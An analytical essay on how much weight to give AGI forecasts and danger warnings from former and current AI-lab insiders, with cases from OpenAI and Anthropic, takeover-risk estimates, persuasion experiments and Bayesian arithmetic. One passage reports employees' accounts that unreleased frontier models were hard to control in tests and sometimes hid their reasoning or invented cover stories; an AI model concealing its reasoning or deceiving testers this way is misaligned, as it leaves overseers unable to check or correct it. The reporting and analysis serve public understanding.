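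The New York Times, which broke the story of Hinton's departure from Google, gave some readers the impression that he had fallen out with the company. Hinton corrected this on Twitter the same day, in a message that Notebookcheck reprinted. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". That week he also predicted, "without much confidence", that machines would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. He had once expected it to take 30 to 50. He was giving a scientist's opinion of his field and did not claim to reveal anything about Google's plans.

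### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose a great deal of money by criticising it. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the company's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. According to Futurism's account of her article, anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). For many people, those shares were worth millions of dollars.

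Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. According to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he conceded that the provision should never have been in the documents, and said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. Piper then reported that company documents with Altman's signature gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity. OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested equity and began releasing former employees from the ban on criticism, though at first outsiders could not tell whether it had contacted all of them.

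The agreements make it risky to interpret a former employee's silence before that date. William Saunders, who worked on controlling very capable AI, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. Four months later he signed a public letter about the risks of AI.

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI on governance, the rules and institutions for managing AI, and left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the equity after OpenAI changed its policy, so articles that say he gave up his shares are out of date. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, said more carefully that he had risked giving up millions of dollars. The podcast's introduction mentions his refusal to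 sign but not his job at OpenAI.

### Leike and Aschenbrenner

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led the company's "superalignment" team, which was trying to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. According to Fortune (2025), Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He also complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. These claims are about how OpenAI treated his team and include no forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Later that month he joined Anthropic to do similar work. "Former OpenAI researcher" is accurate but leaves out that he has worked for one of OpenAI's main competitors ever since.

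Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the same team until OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had only shared a safety document with outside researchers for feedback, and linked his firing to a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his firing. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that the American government would eventually take charge of AGI development.

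Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name as the essays, and by 2025 it was managing more than $1.5 billion. The fund invests on the assumption that AI will advance quickly, so he makes money if his forecast comes true and probably attracts clients if people believe it. He may well have started the fund because he believed the forecast himself. His career became much more lucrative after his dismissal, but a reader who sees only "former OpenAI researcher" might imagine that he sacrificed it to speak out.

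### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees, four were current OpenAI employees, and the other two were a former and a current employee of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the abilities and risks of their systems that they have little obligation to share, so current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to make four commitments:

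- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The letter mentioned human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI but gave no date or probability. The New York Times covered it under the headline "OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance" and also reported Kokotajlo's personal estimates of a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The other 12 signatories had signed a request for whistleblower protections, and some of them may have thought his numbers far too high. Readers could easily have concluded that all 13 insiders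 expected AGI by 2027.

### The resignations of 2026

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, worked on its reasoning models and left in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that he no longer thought it possible to do risky fundamental research at a company so focused on measures such as user growth. He complained that the big AI companies were all developing almost the same technology. Leike had accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety, whereas Tworek thought commercial pressure was hindering scientific breakthroughs. He said AGI would require systems that keep learning after their initial training, and that it could arrive by 2029.

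In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he had led a team researching safeguards. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* overstated his role in its headline but accurately reported that his letter made no specific accusations. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI, and described pressure in society and within organisations to set aside what matters most. He gave no dates. The article also says that Leike left OpenAI "last year", although he left in 2024, which makes his complaint look more recent than it was.

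Axios (2026) presented Sharma's resignation as part of a wave of warnings from AI experts, some of whom were "quitting in protest", in a newsletter that also covered departures from Elon Musk's company xAI. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) added that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. This was a management decision, which may be worrying but did not require anyone to resign or issue a warning. People also leave companies for better jobs or because they are tired, so we can't tell from a run of departures in one week how many had anything to do with danger.

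The resignation that attracted the most attention came in September. Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from enormous amounts of text. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly by racing towards AI that could improve itself. His announcement on X had more than 115 million views within about a day.

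Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told her that he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which might rise in value if people came to believe that AI was about to become extremely powerful, or fall if governments responded by restricting it.

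The word "whistleblower" in that headline usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, but Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried it would have to cut corners in future. An Associated Press report by Huamani (2026) correctly said that his three years of research covered both companies. *Fortune* ran the report under a headline that included *‘Gambling with our lives’*, named only Anthropic and referred to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", although he had worked there for four months. PBS ran the same report under a headline about an Anthropic researcher's resignation, without that mistake.

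### Differences behind the label

| Person | Work | How the job ended | Main subject of public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Neural-network research at Google | Resigned, 2023 | The future |
| Leike | Controlling advanced AI, OpenAI | Resigned, 2024 | Company conduct |
| Kokotajlo | Governance, OpenAI | Resigned, 2024 | Both |
| Aschenbrenner | Controlling advanced AI, OpenAI | Dismissed, 2024 | The future |
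| Tworek | Improving AI's abilities, OpenAI | Resigned, 2026 | Both |
| Sharma | Safeguards, Anthropic | Resigned, 2026 | The state of the world |
| Coxon | Improving AI's abilities, OpenAI and Anthropic | Resigned, 2026 | Both |

The word "researcher" covers jobs that give people different kinds of inside knowledge. Capabilities researchers, who work to make AI systems more able, have a good view of how well the next model is learning and which methods have stopped working. Governance researchers are more likely to know what a company has promised and how its leaders intend to handle powerful AI. Kokotajlo's forecasts cover both subjects, but his job at OpenAI gave him more direct experience of governance. Leike's old team is hard to place because its research was technical but its purpose was to control AI systems.

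A resignation can be a protest, a career move or both, and someone who was fired may have a grievance. Aschenbrenner and Leike worked on the same team and left within weeks of each other, so a possible grievance doesn't make Aschenbrenner less informed than Leike. But saying only that both "left OpenAI" leaves out a dispute about why.

Former insiders also keep that label after their inside knowledge goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI five months before it released its first reasoning model. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) featured him discussing timelines with Ege Erdil in late November 2026, more than two and a half years after he left. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would outdo any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Patel called them both "AI researchers", which described Kokotajlo's current work better than his former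 job would have.

He still has contact with people at the companies. He told 80,000 Hours that he had talked to security staff who assumed Chinese spies had already got into their systems, and he has cited private information as a reason to shorten his forecast. This information is more recent than anything he learned at OpenAI, but it is second-hand, and he acknowledged that nobody had surveyed everyone at the companies. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) also relies on him, as a "former researcher", for the claim that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left. Some of them, including Leike and Sutskever, left after he did, so he can't have observed all the departures from the inside.

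The claim about staff numbers could at least be checked against OpenAI's records, but even a senior employee hasn't seen the events that a prediction about 2027 describes. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Newport doesn't name the engineer, and the story may have changed in the retelling, but if it is accurate, someone who knew OpenAI from the inside was wrong about what would happen there in the next few months.

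Some statements combine the two kinds of claim. In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before 2030. He was well placed to know his colleagues' opinions, and those opinions were about the future. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributed the prediction to Coxon himself. He presumably agrees, given that he resigned, but a report that many experts hold a belief is different evidence from one more person holding it.

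### Former employees who don't warn

Andrej Karpathy helped lead OpenAI in its early years and later ran AI at Tesla. In October 2025 he said in an interview that AGI was about a decade away, and described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, according to Fortune (2025). The head of a prediction-market company responded that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Karpathy's forecast was still more than a decade earlier than the 2047 median from the 2023 survey of researchers, although the two forecasts concern different milestones.

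Other former employees have said little. By January 2025, Sutskever had founded his own AI company. He had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, according to Fortune, although he was reportedly a driving force behind the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. Cullen O'Keefe left OpenAI to become director of research at an institute for AI law.

Reporters have an obvious reason to prefer former insiders who warn of danger. Suppose 100 researchers leave AI companies in a year, and 10 of them think AI is about to become extremely dangerous. Five of the 10 say so publicly, and two of the other 90 each publish an article explaining why they disagree. If newspapers cover four of the warnings and one of the articles, their readers will see four alarmed former insiders and one calm one, although the calm ones outnumber the alarmed by nine to one.

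These numbers are invented, and the real selection could also work in the other direction. OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged criticism, so before May 2024 former employees who were worried may have been less free to speak than those who were content. Many people who leave also take jobs at other AI companies, and could embarrass their new employers by raising alarm in public. Nobody has polled a representative sample of former employees, so it isn't clear whether the ones in the news are more worried than the rest or only more willing to talk.

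### Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent a method of training models on human feedback that the whole industry now uses. He left in 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI to serve on its non-profit board and the board's safety committee, which makes him a current insider as well as a former one.

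His estimates of the danger are easy to mix up because he has given several in a short time, for different events and under different conditions:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | None | 4% |
| 9 September | The same within three years | None | 15% |
| 10 November | Problems with AI prevent you from living normally within a year, because you are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage | None | "maybe 20 percent" |
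| 10 November | AI takeover, with no date given | Companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | AI takeover within a year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within a year | No slowdown | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

The September figures come from a footnote to Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he says they convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is and do not come from a precise model. The 20% and the 10% from November are compatible, since a failed takeover could do a lot of collateral damage. It is less clear how far his estimate of a takeover had risen since September. Proportionally, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so he could have made his remark on 16 November without having changed his mind. But six days earlier he had told an audience in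 Toronto that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming, so his estimate had probably risen.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the figure fairly and noted in the line below the headline that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano had said this in an interview published by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, where he also said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He did not tell Patel where his fellow board members stood on the pause he was proposing.

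Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, covered the Toronto lecture, and her headline also ended with "OpenAI board member". Christiano had said this about most people in the room, without giving a date, but Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, wrote that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death within months. Wilkins also presented the coin flip as perhaps the best odds people could hope for, when Christiano had given those odds for building AI in the fastest and most careless way. To Wilkins's credit, the article quotes Christiano at enough length for a careful reader to notice both problems.

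The label "board member" strengthened the warning because readers could infer that Christiano had seen something alarming at OpenAI. He may have, but the reasons he gave were mostly public. Constantin mentions hundreds of recent mathematical results from AI systems and research by METR, and Christiano's September statement cites published incidents and OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. The label also exposed him to a charge of hypocrisy. Wilkins asked why anyone with such beliefs would sit on the board, a question that would not arise for a former employee. Christiano had already written in September that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

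Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, argued that Christiano's words carry considerable weight because he is a respected safety researcher and held a senior government post, but did not mention the board. For this topic, the most useful approach is to count Christiano as a current insider from September 2026, since he now shares responsibility for overseeing the company, and as a former insider for the five years before. A journalist with room for only one description should probably choose the board, because readers would want to know about it, and add that he was not speaking for it.

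### Current employees, named and unnamed

The day after Coxon resigned, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) grouped him with two people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% "within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Axios summarised all three as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but Hubinger's timeframe runs until 2036, about six years later.

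Hubinger and Marks both said this while working at Anthropic, which weakens the common assumption that only former employees can speak freely. But Anthropic may be unusual in tolerating such statements, and both men work on safety, where these opinions are probably more common and more acceptable than in departments such as sales.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while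 others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

These sources have the recent knowledge that most former insiders lack, and much of what they described was already happening, so they did not have to predict it. But nobody outside Axios can tell whether a particular source trains models, writes policy or works at neither company, since Mills also spoke to people outside the two companies. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen or half the staff. In the replies she printed, neither company disputed that employees had these doubts. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

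The Axios report gave no date for AGI or anything else, and one of its clearest warnings was conditional. A researcher said that if companies kept making models until the models were smarter than people, the models would be able to trick people. Axios still gave the story a headline about models "too powerful to ever release", although some of its sources thought the problem was fixable. Within hours, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) had presented the sources' doubts as terror.

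## Whether leaving a lab makes a forecast more believable

Most readers would probably take a date for AGI more seriously from a former OpenAI researcher than from a stranger. News stories seldom explain why they should, but the reasoning might go like this:

1. People who worked at a frontier AI company saw evidence that outsiders lack.
2. They paid a price for leaving or speaking out, so they must mean what they say.
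3. They have a record of forecasting AI well.
4. They no longer have a stake in what people believe about AI.

A forecaster who met all four conditions would deserve extra weight, but few former insiders do, and each premise supports less than it seems to. The premises are about whether people should believe former insiders. Whether people do believe them is a question for psychologists, who have run experiments on credible speakers since the 1950s.

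### What insiders have seen

AI companies keep a lot to themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, describes "systemic opacity" in the industry and recommends clear protections for whistleblowers as one remedy. It lists gaps in what outsiders know about how companies acquire data, keep their systems safe and secure, and test them before release, and about how the systems affect the world afterwards. An employee could fill in several of these gaps, but none of them concerns when future advances will arrive. Someone who watched a new model learn quickly still has to guess how long that pace will last.

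Lab employees have some evidence about AI timelines that the public lacks, because they use new models before release. They lose this advantage when the company releases the model. If Kokotajlo saw an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model before he left, his advantage ended about five months after his departure. Knowledge of how the company works stays useful for longer. A former employee may know which managers exaggerate, how often plans slip and whether researchers expect their current methods to keep working. All of this could improve a forecast, but readers can't tell how much a given forecast depends on it.

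Kokotajlo's recent forecasts don't seem to depend much on inside information. When the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in April 2026, most of the reasons it gave rested on public figures that anyone could collect and check. Besides METR's measurements, it cited the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner, but noted that many other researchers expected it later.

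### The price of leaving

Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. People rarely do that for a story they have made up, so he was almost certainly sincere about something. But the agreement restricted criticism of the company, so his refusal is good evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise it, and much weaker evidence about whether he expected AGI in 2027 or 2035.

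A short timeline could have made refusing seem like either a larger or a smaller sacrifice. If he thought AGI was a few years away, he might have expected OpenAI's shares to become enormously valuable, but he might also have thought that money would soon matter much less. Other departures are weaker signals. Aschenbrenner did not choose to give anything up, because OpenAI dismissed him, and Leike moved to a competitor within weeks.

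Research on whistleblowers in other industries suggests that paying a price is common but not universal. For Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, the researchers drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, reading interviews and news reports. The ranges below allow for cases in which they could not find the answer:

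| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | at least 87% |
| Grudge | at least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |

A whistleblower can act out of conscience, a grudge and a hope of payment at the same time. Whistleblowers and reporters like to describe motives as noble, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. Their example of someone who benefited is Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement with the energy company she had exposed and still works as a campaigner for clean water.

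These cases can't show how often sincere whistleblowers are right, because the public lists contain only people whose reports succeeded. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and a figure they give for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggests how much it could matter. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, which is more than 500 tips for every award. Presumably most of the senders believed their tips, and many of the tips that earned no award may have been true, since investigations take years and the SEC does not pay for every accurate report.

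Forecasters also differ from the whistleblowers in this sample in what they report. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and in 80% of cases it was still going on, so an investigator could observe it, whereas a forecast about 2029 describes events that no one can observe yet. LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source* quotes the communication scholar O'Keefe, who wrote that a sincere speaker who lacks the relevant knowledge is an unreliable guide, as is an expert who misleads the audience. A resignation can show that a forecaster is sincere, but not that he knows when AGI will arrive.

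### Experiments on credible speakers

The classic experiment on source credibility included two questions about the future of technology. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles, each followed by the name of its supposed source. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. It was attributed to either Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Another discussed whether television would reduce the number of cinemas by 1955, and was attributed to either *Fortune* magazine or a film-gossip columnist. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

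Students moved towards the writer's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trustworthy and 6.6% when it was not. (Hovland and Weiss subtracted the students who moved the other way.) They learned about the same number of facts from both kinds of source. The submarine article produced the largest difference, 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The article on the future of cinemas was the only one that predicted events several years away, and it gave no sign that a credible source helped. The gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*, with 16.7% against 12.9%, but each group had only about 30 students, so this could easily be chance.

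The advantage of a trustworthy source had also disappeared when the students answered the same questions four weeks later. The net change had fallen to about 12% for trustworthy sources and risen to 14% for untrustworthy ones. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their sources.

The late rise in agreement with an untrustworthy source became known as the sleeper effect, and later researchers had trouble finding it. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with 656 participants and never found it, but they did find that a credible source lost influence over time when people had not been ready to argue back. If news about AI works the same way, the words "former OpenAI researcher" may make a forecast much more believable on the day of publication but only slightly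 more believable a month later, when readers remember the predicted date but not who predicted it.

Later experiments varied whether the speaker stood to gain from his argument. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument about the courts from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he called for leniency, but when he argued against his own interest by calling for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor despite his lack of prestige.

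Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken refined this idea in a 1978 experiment, which Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, summarises. Participants read about a western town whose main employer was polluting the river, and then a campaign speech by a lawyer who was running for mayor. The speech always took the environmental side. The experimenters changed what participants knew about the lawyer and his listeners, to create two different reasons for suspicion:

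- Knowledge bias: the speaker's background has given him a slanted picture of the facts. Some participants learned that the lawyer had previously been on the side of environmental interests.
- Reporting bias: the speaker knows the facts but has a reason not to report them honestly. Some participants learned that he was speaking to environmentalists and to businesspeople who depended on tourism.

Participants who suspected a reporting bias thought the lawyer was insincere and his position less valid. Those who suspected a knowledge bias thought he was sincere but could still be wrong, so they found him less persuasive than a lawyer who gave the same speech but had previously been on industry's side.

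Leaving a lab gives audiences less reason to suspect a forecaster of reporting bias, because a former employee no longer has to please the company. It does less to reduce knowledge bias, since many people join AI companies because they already expect AGI, spend several years among colleagues who expect it too, and still expect it when they resign.

By this reasoning, former insiders should be most convincing when their opinions differ from what people would expect given their backgrounds. Karpathy spent years building AI, so his forecast that AGI was about a decade away was more surprising than it would have been from a lifelong sceptic. A warning from Coxon, who had worked on making models more capable, is more surprising than the same warning from someone who went into AI safety because he was already worried. But Wood notes that experimenters did not always find the expected effect, and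 in one study a speaker who took the predictable side seemed slightly less credible but was just as persuasive.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, concludes that credible sources are generally more persuasive, although credibility can be a liability under some conditions. All of this research predates OpenAI, so none of it used a former AI employee as the speaker. The experiments were about submarines, courts and a polluted river, and they can only suggest how people would respond to an AI forecast. A direct test would show people the same forecast, attributed to a "former OpenAI researcher", a "current OpenAI researcher" or a "university researcher", ask how much they believe it, and ask again a month later.

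### Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, described how Kokotajlo expected AI to develop over the next five years. He observed that most fiction writers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events follow from earlier ones and aren't arranged to prove a point.

This essay is the main reason people give for trusting Kokotajlo's forecasts. eWeek wrote in January 2026 that it had earned him credibility by anticipating the chatbot boom and the importance of inference-time scaling, which means giving a model more computing power while it works out an answer. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that "He got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at Diplomacy,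 a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear. In two of these three mistakes he predicted a date that was too late, so he does not always expect things to happen quickly.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" so far* graded each prediction in the essay and called the results "generally very impressive", though accuracy fell in the later years. The grader described the scoring as subjective and changed several scores after showing a draft to Lifland, who had not carefully reviewed every prediction. Kokotajlo has also evaluated the essay himself, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Alexander and Lifland both wrote *AI 2027* with him. Some grades are easy to check, such as those that depend on the date of an export rule, but a stranger might have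 graded the vaguer predictions less generously.

A good record can also result from selection. Suppose 50 people published five-year scenarios in 2021 and each had a 5% chance of looking prophetic through luck alone. The chance that at least one would look prophetic is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and people would still be talking about that one. Luck is probably not the main explanation here, because few people wrote anything so detailed and he was right about many separate things. It is harder to know how unusual his expectations were. If most people who followed language models closely in 2021 expected much the same, the essay is evidence that the whole group understood the technology, and only weaker evidence of his personal skill.

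Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is no evidence that working at a lab improves forecasts, since he wrote it the year before OpenAI hired him. His record is a reason to listen to him in particular, and would be just as good a reason if he had never worked there. But that record covers a period of fairly steady progress, and his accuracy declined towards the end of it. His recent forecasts depend on AI research speeding up sharply once AI does most of it, and the 2021 essay did not test whether that will happen.

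Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* after OpenAI dismissed him, so his essays are a better test of what a former insider can foresee. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a grader sorted eight of his major predictions in mid-2026:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | 3 |
| Clearly wrong | 1 |
| Open | 2 |
| Too early to grade | 2 |

The three predictions on track concern the growth of AI's abilities, the pace of scaling and companies' capital spending. The wrong one was that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. *How did Leo do?*, an evaluation from the spring of 2026, picked a different prediction as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the evaluation put the best figure so far at $60 billion. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor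 of two, with months to go, did not seem that bad. This is a respectable record, but the essays are famous for predicting AGI by 2027, and that deadline has not yet passed.

Two authors are too few to support a conclusion about former insiders in general, and both are well known partly because some of their forecasts went well. A fair comparison would take everyone who left a frontier company in a given year, collect any forecasts they made, and compare their accuracy with that of outsiders' forecasts from the same time. The sample would have to include people whose forecasts failed badly, like the engineer in Newport's story.

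### Stakes that remain after leaving

People who resign give up their salaries but may have other interests in what the public believes. Aschenbrenner's investment fund, Coxon's OpenAI shares and Leike's job at a competitor are examples. Other former insiders may have a book to sell or a non-profit to run. An organisation that studies the dangers of AI would find it harder to raise money if its staff said dramatic change was unlikely before 2060.

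None of these interests makes a forecast wrong, and some of them arose because of the forecast. But someone who has invested in AGI or started a non-profit to prepare for it has more to lose by changing their mind. This can affect what they believe as well as what they are willing to say, since people tend to examine unwelcome evidence more critically.

Concern for reputation can discourage a forecaster from changing a prediction, but it also gives him a reason to be accurate. A forecaster whose most famous work has 2027 in its title will find it awkward to say 2045, yet he also wants people to believe him in 2030. The AI Futures Project publicly lengthened its timelines in 2025 and then graded its own scenario unfavorably. People who cared only about attention would probably not have done this, so it is a better reason to trust the group than its founder's departure from OpenAI.

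### How much one warning is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers by the end of 2028. She then reads that someone who has left an AI company is publicly warning that it will. If the claim is true, the chance that some former employee would give such a warning is 0.9. If it is false, the chance is still 0.6, because large companies always produce some people who leave in alarm. (All of these numbers are invented.)

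In 100 such situations, the claim would be true in 20, and she would read a warning in 18 of those. It would be false in 80, and she would read a warning in 48 of those. So she would see a warning 66 times, and the claim would be true in 18 of them:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The warning should raise her estimate only from 20% to 27%, because she would probably have read something similar even if the claim were false.

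The figure of 0.6 may look too high, since very few people who leave a company denounce it. But the reader has learned only that at least one person did. Suppose 100 people leave in a year, and each has a 0.9% chance of giving a public warning if the claim is false and a 2.3% chance if it is true. The chance of at least one warning is then 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6, if the claim is false, and 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 0.9, if it is true. The size of the company and the way the reader hears of the warning make a large difference:

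| What the reader learns | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| At least one of 100 leavers gave a warning | 27% |
| A particular leaver, whom she picked in advance, gave a warning | 39% |
| At least one of 500 leavers gave a warning | 20% |
| None of the 100 leavers gave a warning | 6% |

A warning from a former lab employee is stronger evidence if a reader picked that person before knowing what they would say, because they could easily have given no warning. Newspapers instead pick people because they gave a warning. With 500 former employees, at least one will almost certainly give a warning whether or not the claim is true, so a report of one warning is almost no evidence for the claim.

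She would change her estimate more if all 100 stayed silent than she does after a warning. The AI Futures Project reasoned similarly about current employees. The group wrote that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it won't happen. Some of them do think so, which the group considered some evidence that it will, "though far from conclusive". But silence is informative only when people are free to speak, and OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged that until May 2024.

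A claim about conduct can justify a much larger change in the reader's estimate. Suppose a former employee says that a company skipped a particular safety test, and the chance that he would say this if it were false is only 0.1, because colleagues could contradict him and the company could sue. With the other numbers unchanged, the reader's estimate rises from 20% to 69%. A former employee's word can therefore be strong evidence about what a company did even if his forecast is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

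Suppose that five companies of the original size each produce a warning that AI will replace researchers by the end of 2028. Each warning is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.9 / 0.6). If the warnings were independent, the reader could multiply her starting odds of 1 to 4 by 1.5 five times, which gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 66%.

But people who work at different AI companies often know one another. Beri and Baker describe the industry as relatively tight-knit and quote Aschenbrenner, who wrote of a "weirdly-small circle" of San Francisco researchers who study the same trends during the week and see one another at weekends. If all five warnings come from people who heard the same rumour from the same source, they count as one piece of evidence, and the reader's estimate should stay at 27%.

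Most real cases lie in between. Suppose once one member of the circle has gone public, each of the others has a 95% chance of agreeing if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Each further warning then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06. The four further warnings together raise her estimate from 27% to 32%, less than half of what it would be if she treated the warnings as independent.

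Agreement is more informative when the people who agree have little else in common. According to a social psychology textbook from Macmillan, people are more reassured on matters of fact when someone dissimilar agrees with them, because someone similar may have seen the same faulty information. For an AI forecast, agreement among five former colleagues who all rely on METR's task lengths is less informative than agreement between two people who have never met and use different methods. Such independence is hard to find, because METR's results now appear in a large share of serious timeline forecasts, including those of people who have never worked at a lab.

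### Current insiders and the marketing objection

Current insiders know more about the newest models than people who have left, but their forecasts are easier to dismiss as marketing. If investors believe that AI will soon do most office work, they will pay more for shares in a company that builds it. Critics suspect warnings of danger for the same reason, since a product that could destroy humanity must be very powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

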